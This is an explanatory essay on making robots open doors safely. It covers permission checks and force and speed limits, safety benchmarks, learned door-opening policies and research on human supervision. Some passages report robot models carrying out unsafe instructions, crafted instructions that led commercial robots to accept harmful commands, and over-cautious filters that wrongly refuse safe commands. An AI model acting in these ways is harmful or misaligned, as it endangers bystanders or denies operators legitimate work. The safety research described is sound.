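SayCan, a system that Google researchers published in 2022, used a simple rule to connect language with what a robot could do. The robot had a fixed list of skills. For each one, a language model estimated how relevant the skill was to the instruction, and a separate learned estimate gave its chance of success in the current situation. The robot chose the skill with the highest product:

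score = relevance × probability of success

Suppose someone tells the robot to "let the visitor in". Opening the door has a relevance of 0.6 and a 30% chance of success, so it scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. Calling a member of staff has a relevance of 0.3 and a 90% chance of success, so it scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. The robot chooses the skill with the higher score, so it calls staff.

That is probably the right decision, but the robot makes it only because it is bad at opening doors. If training raises its success rate above 45%, opening the door scores more than 0.27 and the robot starts letting visitors in, even though nobody has decided to allow this. The product has no term for permission or harm, so a more capable robot can become less safe under the same rule.

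Adding a third factor for safety does not solve this. If the robot succeeds at 90% of doors and opening this one gets a safety factor of 0.8, the score is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43, still well above 0.27. The software has to check permission before it scores the actions. It first removes every action the robot may not take at this door, then chooses among the rest, and asks a person if none remain.

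Newer reasoning models can write a plan instead of scoring a fixed list of options, but the developer still has to give permission. Google makes developers responsible for keeping the robot's surroundings safe, and warns that its models can make mistakes and that robots can cause damage.

### What "open the door" leaves out

In a command, "the door" may refer to any of several doors. TROOPER's detector looked for a stretch at least a metre wide that was set back from the wall. That worked on a course with one door, but every door in an office corridor could fit that description. A person would usually know from the conversation which door the speaker meant, but a robot needs a door number or a marked picture, or has to ask.

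The robot also cannot tell from the command whether the door should stay shut. The door may be closed to keep out smoke, protect a private conversation or stop a child from reaching the stairs, and the robot cannot infer the reason from the handle. "Open" is also ambiguous, because the speaker may want the door left open or may want the robot to go through and close it.

A solid door hides anyone on the other side from the robot's cameras. Any check for people behind the door needs to come just before it moves, because a corridor that was empty when the operator gave the command may have someone in it when the robot starts to push. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 14 metres in 10 seconds.

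A force limit is harder to put into words. Suppose the door's closer normally requires a push of 30 newtons at a handle 0.8 metres from the hinge. If the robot is limited to 45 newtons there, a person pushing back at the same distance would feel about 15 newtons before the robot reached its limit. That force doubles to 30 newtons at 0.4 metres from the hinge and reaches 600 newtons at 2 centimetres, where fingers can get caught. A force limit at the handle therefore does not protect fingers at the hinge. It also does not limit the energy of a door that is already swinging, which quadruples when the speed doubles, so the command needs a speed limit as well.

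A short command doesn't specify what the robot should do if the door is locked. It could push harder, look for another door, fetch a key or wait. The robot can also mistake a person holding the door shut for a stuck latch, so it needs a limit on repeated attempts.

### A complete command for a corridor door

The command below is for a robot leaving a print room through a push door with a lever handle and a closer. The operator is elsewhere and can see the corridor through a building camera. The figures are illustrative, and those for real use would have to be based on measurements at the actual door and a risk assessment.

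| Part of the command | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Door 2.14, from the print room to the second-floor corridor, as outlined in the attached picture |
| Result | The robot stands in the corridor, clear of the door's swing, with the door closed and latched behind it |
| Permission | One passage, within the next five minutes |
| Conditions before unlatching | The fire alarm is silent. The handle is within 3 cm of its stored position. The operator confirms that the corridor is clear for 5 m on each side of the door, using a picture no more than 3 seconds old when the door starts to move. |
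| Force and speed | At most 45 N at the handle when pushing and 3 N·m when turning it. The outer edge of the door moves no faster than 0.25 m/s. |
| Area | The robot stays within 1.5 m of the doorway on either side and keeps its hands at least 20 cm from the hinge. |
| Stop pushing and ask if | The handle does not turn after two attempts, the door does not move at the force limit, the door stops before it is fully open, or a person appears in the area. |
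| Not allowed | Using a shoulder to force the door, trying another door, or carrying on after the permission expires |
| Proof of completion | A picture of the closed door from the corridor, a latch-sensor reading, the robot's final position and the highest force it used |

Permission allows the robot to use this door for this purpose, and the conditions determine whether it can do so safely now. If the corridor is busy, the robot waits and checks again without needing new permission to leave the room. The five-metre clear zone is based on walking speed. A person walks about 4.2 metres in three seconds, so someone just outside the zone when the camera took the picture should not reach the door in that time. Someone running could, which is another reason for the speed limit.

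Proof that the robot finished the task is easy to overlook. Reaching the corridor shows that the robot went through the doorway, but not that the door closed. Lockheed Martin said that vision able to recognise an open door was one of the critical abilities its robot still needed. If the robot reports only "done", the operator has to trust the same software that may have made the mistake.

Typing all this for every door would be tedious, but most of it can be stored in a template for door 2.14, leaving the operator to choose the door, give permission and check the corridor. A language model could use that template to turn "go and wait in the corridor" into a draft command. The model should not be able to change the limits, and separate software on the robot should enforce them even if the model's draft conflicts with them.

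### Whether robot models recognise an unsafe instruction

Developers also hope the model itself will spot a bad instruction. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a large collection of safety questions for models that control robots. It also proposed generating written rules of behaviour from examples of undesirable situations, then amending them automatically so that the model's judgements match the benchmark more closely.

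*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the upgraded ASIMOV-2.0, which covers rare real-world injuries better, adds generated video and includes questions about physical constraints. For some questions, a model must judge how severe a risk is and what an action would lead to. For example, it might have to predict what would happen if a robot pushed a door with a child sitting behind it.

A correct answer on ASIMOV shows that the model can recognise a risk when someone describes it, but not that the robot would leave the door alone, because the benchmark tests judgement without carrying anything out. HazardArena tests actions and, as summarised in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that vision-language-action models carried out both safe and unsafe tasks when the two required the same movement. This result is more relevant to doors, because pushing a door into an empty corridor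 and pushing it into a person begin with the same movement. Training a model to control a robot may erode some of the knowledge it had gained from language and images, which could partly explain the result.

*Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models* (2024) found that robots followed plainly unsafe instructions, such as ones that made objects fall off a table, and that even safe instructions could lead to unexpected, unsafe actions, so filtering the instructions was not enough. These models are now about two years old, and newer ones may refuse more often. But better refusal would not prevent harm when the robot carries out a harmless instruction badly, or when the instruction doesn't mention a person and the camera doesn't show them.

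People can also misuse robots deliberately. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* notes that carefully crafted instructions have already led robots on the market to accept harmful commands.

### Confirmation, permitted actions and refusal

Confirmation works best when it shows how the robot has interpreted the command. If the robot asks "Shall I open the door?", the operator can say yes while thinking of a different door. A picture with the chosen handle outlined and the planned footsteps drawn on the floor makes that mistake visible. MIT's team gave its operators this kind of preview and relied on it heavily. Planning arm movements that avoided collisions took 10 to 60 seconds, so the team removed the collision constraints and had the operator look for collisions instead.

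Approving each plan takes the operator's time and attention. At five seconds each, approving the nine plans that MIT's robot used at the door would add 45 seconds. Marion and colleagues prompted the operator more selectively. In the months before the Finals, they replaced steps that often failed with ones that involved the operator, typically to check the software's estimate of where an object was. This is a sensible way to decide when to ask, provided the developer also accounts for rare mistakes with serious consequences.

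A list of permitted actions can limit the robot without relying on attention. A reasoning model might call a door-opening function with a door number and a purpose, and ordinary software could reject any combination that is not on the list. If the server room is not listed, the robot cannot open it, however persuasively someone asks. This protection disappears if the model can also run its own code on the motors or send free text to a movement model, since that text could request any action.

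Lists of permitted actions have to be kept up to date, and they block useful actions that nobody foresaw. They can also allow actions that are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, a robot may have permission to open both the inner and outer doors of a secure entrance, which should never be open at the same time. The list then needs a rule that covers the state of the building as well as the action.

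Refusal by a model is more flexible than a fixed list because a model can assess situations that no list covers, but it also refuses some safe commands and accepts some unsafe ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is unsafe, and a filter catches 90% of unsafe commands but wrongly refuses 2% of safe ones. Over 1,000 commands, it will refuse about 20 safe ones and, on average, 0.9 unsafe ones. Roughly 96% of its refusals will be wrong, and operators will soon learn to override them. A filter that looks for suspicious words can also miss a harmful request in ordinary language.

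When a command is doubtful, it is usually better for the robot to ask than to refuse outright, but someone has to be available to answer. If nobody answers, the robot can leave an ordinary office door shut and step back. During a fire, that could leave it standing in an escape route, so the site needs to decide in advance where the robot should go when the alarm sounds.

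## Carrying out the command with a learned policy

A developer can train a neural network to produce the robot's movements instead of programming each step of going through a door, such as gripping the handle and then turning it. Xue and colleagues, from NVIDIA and three universities, did this with DoorMan, the policy that controls the door-opening robot they presented in December 2025. DoorMan takes colour images and joint readings from a G1 humanoid and produces new movement targets 50 times a second, from the approach until the robot is through the doorway.

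DoorMan works on top of an existing whole-body controller, so it did not have to learn to walk from scratch. It learned the rest in simulation, in three phases.

### A teacher with perfect information

The first phase produces a teacher, a policy that works only in simulation because it needs information no real robot has. The simulator supplies the exact position of the door relative to the robot, the position of each hand relative to the handle, and the contact forces on 18 parts of the hands. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries movements, receives a score and shifts towards those that scored well.

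Xue and colleagues divide the scoring into six stages: walking to the door, bringing a hand near the handle, grasping it, opening the door, swinging the panel and passing through. In the opening stage, the teacher's score rises as the handle turns towards 45 degrees and the hinge towards 90.

Reinforcement learning can only improve on movements the robot has tried, and an untrained robot that starts in front of a door hardly ever turns the handle. If it gets a usable grip in one run out of 100, and one such grip in 100 leads to a turned handle, then in 10,000 runs it gets 100 usable grips and turns the handle once. The other 99 grips mostly lead to penalties, which can teach the robot to avoid the handle.

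The remedy relies on the simulator's ability to save and restore any situation. When a run reaches a new stage, the software saves a snapshot of the robot and the door, and it keeps the latest 100 for each stage. Later runs begin either at the normal starting position or from one of these snapshots. The starting situations follow the mixture

ρ = α₁·ρ₁ + α₂·ρ₂ + … + α_K·ρ_K

where ρ₁ to ρ_K are the distributions of starting situations for the K stages, and each α is the share of runs that start in that stage. The shares add up to 1. If half of the 10,000 runs in the example start with a saved grip, the robot practises turning the handle about 5,050 times and succeeds about 50 times.

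With 100 snapshots, the teacher reached every stage after about 1,700 rounds of training. With ten it needed more than 4,000, and with none it never learned to grasp the handle reliably enough to go on. The method still depends partly on luck, because a run has to reach a stage once before there is a snapshot to start from.

### A student with a camera

A real G1 is not given the door's position, so the second phase trains a student policy that uses only the robot's own sensors. The policy receives a colour image, the joint angles and velocities, and how fast the body is turning. It also has a short memory, which helps when the robot's hand hides the handle.

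DoorMan's student learned by DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student controls the simulated robot, and at each moment the teacher supplies the movement it would have made from there, so the student gets corrections for its own mistakes. Copying recordings of the teacher is the simplest way to train a student, but once the student drifts a few centimetres from the teacher's path, the recordings no longer cover its situation and its errors grow.

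*ViLoMan* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters for a humanoid that closes doors. In simulation, a student that only copied recordings closed the door in 32% of test runs, against 78% with DAgger. On the real robot, it succeeded in 15 of 40 runs, against 32 of 40 with DAgger.

DoorMan's student also had to work in buildings it had never seen. The simulator varied the size, weight and stiffness of the doors, changed their surface materials about once a second and drew on more than 5,000 lighting backgrounds. When Xue and colleagues left all surfaces a default grey, the student succeeded at 5% to 20% of unfamiliar simulated doors, compared with 81% to 86% with the full variety. Varying the lighting mattered most for pull doors, where success fell by 25 percentage points without it.

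### Fine-tuning on success or failure

After the second phase, the student's success rate stalled at 50% to 70% in simulation, while the teacher reached 80% to 90%. Further copying of the teacher could not close this gap. The teacher is given the handle's position and doesn't need to see it, so its actions never demonstrate how to keep the handle in view.

In the third phase the student practises without the teacher. Its score depends mainly on whether the run succeeded, with small penalties for fast or jerky movements. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each run with the others in its group:

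Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Here Rᵢ is the score of run i, std(R) is the standard deviation of the group's scores, and Aᵢ is the run's advantage. If only the first of four runs succeeds, and we ignore the small penalties, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful run has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has −0.58. The algorithm makes the movements in the successful run more likely and those in the other three less likely. If three of the four runs succeed, each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has −1.73. A cap on the size of each update keeps one lucky run from changing the policy too much.

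If all four runs fail, their scores are equal and the student learns nothing from comparing them. The method therefore works only if the student already succeeds some of the time. Scores for successful runs differ only by the small penalties, so a run that throws the door open counts about as much as one that opens it gently.

Fine-tuning made the student about as good as its teacher. The student also picked up habits that the teacher never showed it, such as keeping the handle near the centre of the image. Xue and colleagues list the training time on their project page as six hours on one graphics processor for the first phase, 24 hours on 32 for the second and 12 hours on 64 for the third, a total of about 1,540 processor-hours.

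### DoorMan against people with headsets

Xue and colleagues then compared DoorMan with people who steered the same robot through the same whole-body controller. Each trial began with the G1 one metre from the door and facing its centre, with its heading varied by up to 0.3 radians (17 degrees) either way. The robot succeeded if it reached a point one metre beyond the door frame.

The operators used the headset and controllers to guide the robot's hands, position its head and fingers, and set its waist height, walking speed and walking direction. The experts had more than three months of full-time practice steering robots, and the newcomers had less than a day.

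| Who chose the movements | Success rate | Average time (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| DoorMan | 83% | 15.4 s |
| Experts | 80% | about 20 s |
| Newcomers | 60% | 22.6 s |

The times are reconstructed from reported differences. According to the project page, DoorMan was up to 7.15 seconds faster than people, and according to the paper, its largest advantage was 31.7%, over newcomers. If both figures describe the same gap, the newcomers averaged 22.6 seconds and DoorMan 15.4. The paper gives the advantage over experts as both 23.1% and 23.8%, but with either figure the experts averaged about 20 seconds.

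A bigger problem is that Xue and colleagues do not report, in the main text or the appendices, how many real-world trials they ran or how many operators took part. The 120 trials they mention for each training setting took place in simulation. Without a real-world trial count, the three-point lead over experts could easily be due to chance.

The operators' difficulties are more informative than the percentages. They often misjudged the springs in the handle and the hinge, could not tell whether the robot was leaning by the right amount, and did not follow the arc of the swinging door. A headset without force feedback conveys little of this, and months of practice did not make up for the missing feedback. Experience raised the success rate by 20 points but, if the reconstructed times are right, saved only about two and a half seconds. The comparison is therefore good evidence that steering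 a humanoid through a door with this kind of interface is slow, even for experts.

Nobody watched DoorMan and stepped in when it went wrong, so the comparison does not show how well supervised autonomy would work. If a supervisor could rescue half of the failed runs by backing the robot up and starting again, the success rate would rise from 83% to 91.5%. A supervisor who kept interrupting good runs might lower it. The comparison also leaves out assisted control, which let newcomers at IHMC open a door in every trial, though with a different robot that did not have to walk through.

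DoorMan ran on a desktop workstation with a powerful graphics card, not on the robot. If the connection fails, a robot set up this way loses contact with both the policy and its operator.

### Push doors from a video, and closing doors

DoorMan practised on many invented doors. *Video2DoorTraversal* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started from one real door and a phone video of it. Its software estimates the door's size and the handle's position from the video, then builds a simulated copy with a working hinge and handle. An AI agent fills in a program made of seven skills, such as approaching the handle, rotating it and pushing the door. The agent runs the program in simulation, looks for the cause of any failure and adjusts distances and speeds until the robot gets through. A policy then learns from 200 successful simulated runs. People can read the program that produced those runs, but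 the policy, a neural network, controls the robot at the real door.

The robot has four legs with wheels and a single arm, so it does not have to balance on two feet. It got through five push doors that Tang and colleagues had copied in simulation in 169 of 175 trials (97%), taking about 13 seconds on average. On three similar doors that were new to the policy, it succeeded in 85 of 105 trials (81%). The 81% rate is closer to what could be expected in an unfamiliar building, but it covers only doors that resemble the one in the video.

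Tian and colleagues trained a G1 to close an open door. They took 71 recorded clips of people closing doors, adapted the movements to the robot's body and added generated motions of walking up to the door. Their student policy receives depth images of only 64 by 36 pixels and sets targets for all 29 body joints, without a separate walking controller. They tested eight combinations of door angle and starting position, with five trials each. The robot closed the door in 32 of the 40 trials and took 6.6 seconds on average.

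"Closed" here means open by less than 10 degrees, so the free edge of a door one metre wide can still be 17 centimetres from the frame. That would not satisfy a command to leave the door latched, and it would be useless for a fire door.

| Policy | Robot | Task | Runs on the robot? | Real-world successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues | G1 humanoid | Open push and pull doors and walk through | No | 83%, number of trials not reported |
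| Tang and colleagues | Wheeled legs, one arm | Open push doors and drive through | Yes | 169 of 175 on prepared doors, 85 of 105 on new ones |
| Tian and colleagues | G1 humanoid | Close a door | Yes | 32 of 40 |

### What is left to inspect

IHMC's operators can run or edit one sub-step at a time, but DoorMan's operator can only approve or reject the whole traversal. DoorMan's six stages are used only to score its teacher. The student produces movement targets that don't mark where grasping ends and turning begins.

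This matters most once the door is open, when an operator would want to check the far side before the robot walks through. DoorMan's teacher lost points for standing still while the door was swinging and earned extra points for finishing early. The training therefore discouraged the kind of pause that confirmation would require, and Xue and colleagues do not report whether the robot can resume after one. A developer who wants that pause has to include it in the training or use separate policies for opening the door and walking through.

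A learned policy also takes longer to correct than a script. If a scripted hand grips a lever two centimetres too close to its pivot, a developer can change one number. To move a learned grip, the developer has to change the scoring or the simulated doors and train the network again. The new network may behave differently at doors where the old one worked, so the developer has to retest those doors too.

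People can still inspect some parts of a learned policy, and the scoring table is the most useful. In the opening stage, DoorMan's teacher earns points for pushing with up to 20 newtons, but no entry sets a maximum for that push. Touching the frame or the panel carries a small penalty, and no entry concerns people. The ranges of the simulated doors are also useful. Handle heights ran from 0.85 to 0.95 metres, so DoorMan never practised with a lever at 1.05 metres. It might still open that door, but the people responsible for the robot would need to test it first.

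This material describes the training, but many failures appear only when the robot moves. Xue and colleagues show DoorMan stuck on a door frame, misjudging a distance and facing a door in a state that the simulation did not model. The operator may have no sign that anything is wrong until the hand closes on empty air. A robot can also fail without falling. In simulated tests by Tian and colleagues, the robot stayed upright in 99.8% of runs but closed the door in only 77.6%, so in more than a fifth of runs it ended up standing beside a door it had not closed.

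Written steps don't always show how reliably a robot will carry them out. In July 2024, IHMC used a behaviour tree with 178 nodes to have a robot search a building, and nobody could have predicted from those nodes how often a two-fingered gripper would slip off a lever. But when the gripper slips, the operator knows which node was running and can change that node.

Some designs restore part of this information. The policy from Tang and colleagues also predicts whether the gripper has a stable hold, how far the handle has turned and how far the door has opened. In real-world runs, these predictions changed in step with the task, and an operator's screen could display them. But the policy does not use them to choose its movements, so the screen could show a turned handle while the arm is doing something else. The policy also produces four seconds of commands at a time, which software could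 check or display as a preview.

*StageACT* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives a humanoid's door-opening policy the current stage of the task as an extra input. Changing that input can send the robot back to an earlier stage, for example to grasp the handle again after a slip. The operator can thus once again select a named step, although the network still determines which movements belong to it. Xue and colleagues criticise *StageACT* for testing in the same scene and lighting as its training data.

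Tian and colleagues tested two systems in which a vision-language model sent readable commands, in the form of walking speeds and wrist positions, to a separate controller. These systems closed the door in 17% and 21% of simulated test runs, far less often than the policy the team had trained specifically to close doors. The vision-language models were given only written prompts, so the comparison does not separate the effect of readable commands from the effect of training.

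### One learned step in a written sequence

Nobody has to give the whole task to a network. A behaviour tree can include one node that runs a learned policy, with written steps before and after it. "Open the door" is then a named step again, and ordinary software determines when the policy may start, how long it may run and what counts as finished. For the push door in the print-room example, the rules around an opening policy might look like this:

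| Moment | Written rule |
|---|---|
| Before the policy starts | The robot is about 1 m from the door and within 0.3 radians of facing it, as in DoorMan's tests. The operator's permission is still valid. |
| While it runs | The hand pushes with at most 45 N. The policy has 30 seconds. |
| To count as finished | A measurement that does not come from the policy shows the door open by at least 80 degrees, and the robot is standing still. |
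| If it fails | The robot lets go, steps back and tries once more, then asks the operator. |

A learned policy usually sets target positions rather than forces, so the force limit has to be converted into a limit on position. At an arm stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, 45 newtons corresponds to a target 9 centimetres beyond the hand's actual position. Software between the policy and the motors can keep the target within that distance, whatever the network outputs. If the policy was trained without this limit, the door may respond in ways that did not occur in training, so the simulation should include the limit too.

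IHMC wrote checks like those in the table for its own scripted movements in April 2024. After the grasp, the software compares the hand's position with its target. After the pull, it checks the handle's position. If the handle has hardly moved, the latch did not release, and if the handle is far from the hand, the hand slipped off. After any of these failures, the robot returns to the start of the grasp. Calvert and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a person disturbed the robot five times by holding the door shut, pulling it closed and pushing the robot's hand away. The robot started again each time and got through the door.

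These checks do not depend on how the robot produced the movement, so they could also monitor a learned policy. IHMC's rule would still need a limit on repeated attempts, in case a person is holding the door shut.

Retries could make a learned policy much more reliable. If each attempt succeeds 83% of the time and failures are independent, two attempts give a success rate of 1 − 0.17² = 97%. In practice, failures will often be related. A network that misjudges the distance to a glossy door will probably misjudge it again from the same spot, so it makes sense to move the robot before the second attempt.

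Dividing the task into stages also slows the robot down if it has to stop between them. Tang and colleagues say their robot is fast partly because it has no slow transitions between stages. Written sequences can avoid some of these stops by overlapping their steps. In March 2024, IHMC's Nadia walked through a spring-loaded push door in 14 seconds without stopping, although it had stubs instead of hands and needed a printed marker to locate the door.

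From March to October 2025, IHMC also tried to add learned policies to its own behaviour system, using vision-language-action models for sub-steps such as opening the door. The team could not reproduce the results others had reported and went back to pre-written movements. Calvert and colleagues concluded that these models were not ready to use off the shelf and still required expertise, perhaps even an "artistic" talent. They also acknowledged that their own software may have contained a bug.

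Seven months of work by an experienced laboratory suggest that the arrangement takes a lot of effort, but because there may have been a bug, they are weak evidence about whether it can work. IHMC also did not test a policy like DoorMan, which learned one task by practising it in simulation and does not have to interpret worded instructions. The laboratory has not given up on learning altogether. Its 2026 additions for the humanoid Alex include an action called "RL Mimic", whose name suggests a movement trained by reinforcement learning and run as a single node.

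## Supervising a robot that chooses its own sub-steps

Whether a script or a neural network picks the sub-steps, the operator watches the robot instead of moving it. An operator who steers the robot's hand towards a lever knows where the hand has just been and where it is going, because they chose those movements, but one who only pressed "go" has to work this out from a screen, often just as something goes wrong. Operators who only watch also get no practice in steering, and they can miss small warnings, such as a lever that gets stiffer from week to week.

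### Why watching is harder than it looks

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described these losses in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over requires physical skills, which fade without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process smoothly to a new setting, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the takeover requires more skill than ordinary work did.

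Taking over control also requires understanding what the process is doing, which takes time. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once can use only the information in front of them.

Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Alarms can alert operators to problems, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

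A robot can get through a door in 15 or 20 seconds, which leaves a supervisor no time to work out what is happening once trouble starts. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response, and advised against building the process if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable. At a door, this advice applies to balance and contact forces. Slower problems, such as a locked latch or a wrong choice of door, are better left to a person.

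Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a door closer stiffens, the whole-body controller can make the robot lean harder into the door, and the operator's screen will show nothing unusual until the robot reaches its force limit. A display that reads "pushing with 38 of 45 newtons" would reveal the trend earlier than one that reads "door opening".

Bainbridge also worried that the first automated plants depended on operators who had learned their skills under manual control, and that the people who replaced them would not have those skills. Similarly, many operators in robot laboratories have steered robots by hand, but someone hired to watch ten finished robots may never have done so.

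### Experiments with operators out of the loop

Bainbridge's paper argues from other people's plant and laboratory studies. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of the argument directly. People worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a problem, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. When the system failed, they had to decide for themselves. Slower decisions after the failure were associated with poorer situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next.

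How much awareness people lost depended on how much control they kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working out a decision to passively following one. If so, an operator could watch the door screen throughout and still be slow to take over.

Endsley later called the general problem an automation conundrum. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016) reports that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisors are to notice critical information and be able to take over.

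In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments on this trade-off. "DOA" is the degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is named for the idea that a taller tree has further to fall. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked these degrees and their results from low to high, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 means that a measure rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every increase.

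| Measure | Experiments | Mean correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

These figures show how consistently a measure changed but not by how much, so nobody can use them to calculate how many seconds a door operator would lose. Four of the 11 experiments found no effect on awareness, and two found that it improved with more automation.

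The harm seemed greatest when the automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Among experiments that crossed that boundary, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured this, so the figure is weak evidence. The boundary still matters for doors, because a robot given a goal-level command both finds the lever and chooses how to grasp it.

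Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the effect. In a response to another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone can predict performance in a complex system from experiments on simple ones, and said they would rather derive design principles from complex systems.

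The disagreement matters less for a robot operator with a few hours' training, because that operator has more in common with the students than with the nuclear operators. The laboratory results are a weaker guide for a professional control room whose staff have years of experience. In both cases, it makes sense to stage failures on the screen the operators use and measure how they respond.

Some of this research involves robots, although not walking ones. Li, Wickens and colleagues studied people controlling a simulated robot arm, both in routine work and when something unusual happened. Their experiment had the most consistent pattern in the meta-analysis. With each increase in automation, routine performance improved, workload fell and awareness got worse. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people a simulated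 control task. Automating the execution of actions helped in normal operation but hurt recovery after a failure, and recovery is what matters to someone who has to take over a robot's hand halfway through turning a lever.

A newer meta-analysis by Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, covers studies from 2000 to 2025 of adaptive automation, in which work moves between person and machine during the task. It found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. Trust was healthier when an event or the operator's own state triggered the change, and when the system made the change visible. This supports having a robot ask for more help at an unfamiliar door, as long as the screen shows the reason. The studies come from various industrial settings, so the size of the gain with humanoids is still unknown.

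### What belongs on the door screen

IHMC designs its operator screens with a method called coactive design, which starts from what the person and the robot need from each other. The team charts these dependencies and revises them as the system develops. Calvert and colleagues say that IHMC used the method for its interface at the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals, and cite a later analysis that credits it with part of the team's success. IHMC finished second, but one contest result can't show how much of that was due to the method rather than the robot or the people. The method's three requirements are still a useful checklist for designing a screen.

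Observability means that the operator can find out what the robot is doing and what information it is using. For the print-room door, the screen would outline the detected handle in the camera image and show the software's confidence. This number is only useful if it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten handles rated at 90% are the right handle. The operator should also be able to see what the number is based on, because "handle found in 19 of the last 30 frames" is more informative than "63%".

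The display could also show the entry and exit conditions of IHMC's sub-steps, which determine whether each sub-step can start and whether it succeeded. An operator who sees that the hand reached the lever but the lever did not turn can tell that the failure came after the reach.

Predictability means the operator can anticipate what the robot will do next. IHMC's screen shows the planned arm position as a transparent arm before the real one moves, and Calvert and colleagues have since added a preview mode and a timeline of the behaviour. The timeline is useful because the sub-steps overlap, so highlighting one "current step" would leave out part of what the robot is doing. The operator can set each sub-step to start after a particular earlier one has finished, so the chest may be turning while the hand is opening.

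Directability means the operator can change what the robot does. At a minimum, this requires a pause button. IHMC's operators can also drag the planned hand position with a mouse, nudge it with the keyboard and adjust how hard the fingers grip. If the preview shows the hand two centimetres below the lever, the operator can move it up and let the robot continue. The screen should also show which movements a pause will stop, since a robot that is pulling a door while stepping backwards may have to finish the step.

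Learned policies make some of this supervision harder. The table compares IHMC's scripted door program with DoorMan, a learned policy that goes through a door without marking the stages of the task.

| Requirement | On the screen | Scripted sub-steps | Learned policy like DoorMan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | Detected handle, confidence, result of each check | The software already has these values | The policy has no list of sub-steps, but separate sensors can measure the handle and the door |
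| Predictability | Preview of the next movement | The planned movement exists before it starts | The policy sets a new target every 20 milliseconds, so there is little to preview |
| Directability | Pause, edit, repeat a step | The operator can change one value and continue | Software can stop the robot, but changing a movement usually means retraining |

Predictability is the hardest property to restore. A developer could first run the policy in a simulated copy of the scene and show the result, but the copy would have to include the stiffness of the door closer, which is unknown until the robot pushes the door. The policy from Tang and colleagues, which plans a few seconds ahead, is easier to preview, although the next camera image may change the plan.

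### Three ways to involve the operator

The strictest arrangement is to have the operator approve each critical step before it starts, but approval can become routine, with the operator clicking "yes" without checking. If one proposed handle in 200 is wrong and an operator reviews 60 proposals in half an hour, there will be no errors to catch in about three out of four half-hour sessions.

It might help to have operators locate the handle themselves instead of approving the robot's choice. They would click on the handle in an unmarked picture, and the robot would continue only if the click landed inside its own outline of the handle. Endsley and Kiris's explanation supports replacing a passive check with an active choice, although their experiment did not involve doors. Deliberately showing wrong handles to keep operators alert is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators will stop trusting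 a system if designers artificially raise its failure rate.

There is also evidence for leaving people a consequential decision. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while pilots did tracking and monitoring tasks by hand. Pilots who kept control of releasing the weapon responded faster in the monitoring task than pilots whose computer also released it. Requiring an operator's permission before a robot opens a door could have a similar effect, provided the operator has enough information to refuse.

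Under approval by exception, the robot announces its next step and starts after, say, five seconds unless the operator objects. This saves clicks, but the operator may notice a problem too late. An operator who says nothing may agree, or may be looking at another robot. The announcement can also be out of date by the time the robot moves, for example if someone has come round the corner. Approval by exception works much better for steps that are easy to reverse, such as walking up to a closed door, than for pushing the door open.

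In the third arrangement, the operator leaves the robot alone until it raises an alert. This takes the least of the operator's time, but it fails when the robot doesn't detect the problem. Tian and colleagues' simulated robot usually stayed upright when it failed to close a door, so a fall alarm would have caught only about one in 100 of these failures.

Alerts need checks that don't depend on the policy, such as a latch sensor or a measurement of the door's angle. The simplest check is a time limit. DoorMan takes about 15 seconds on average, so a robot that is not through the door after a minute should alert the operator, whatever its software reports. The operator's computer should also raise an alarm when the robot stops sending messages, because a crashed robot can't send an alert.

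Operators learn to ignore a system that raises false alarms, as they do with over-cautious command filters. If a robot calls for help at the 5% of doors where it needs it, and also at 5% of the others, nearly half of its calls will be false alarms.

An operator can combine these arrangements for a single door. The robot could announce its approach and let the operator veto it, wait for explicit permission to open the door, and then handle the grasp itself unless a check fails. How much of this an operator can manage depends on how many robots they supervise.

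### One operator and several robots

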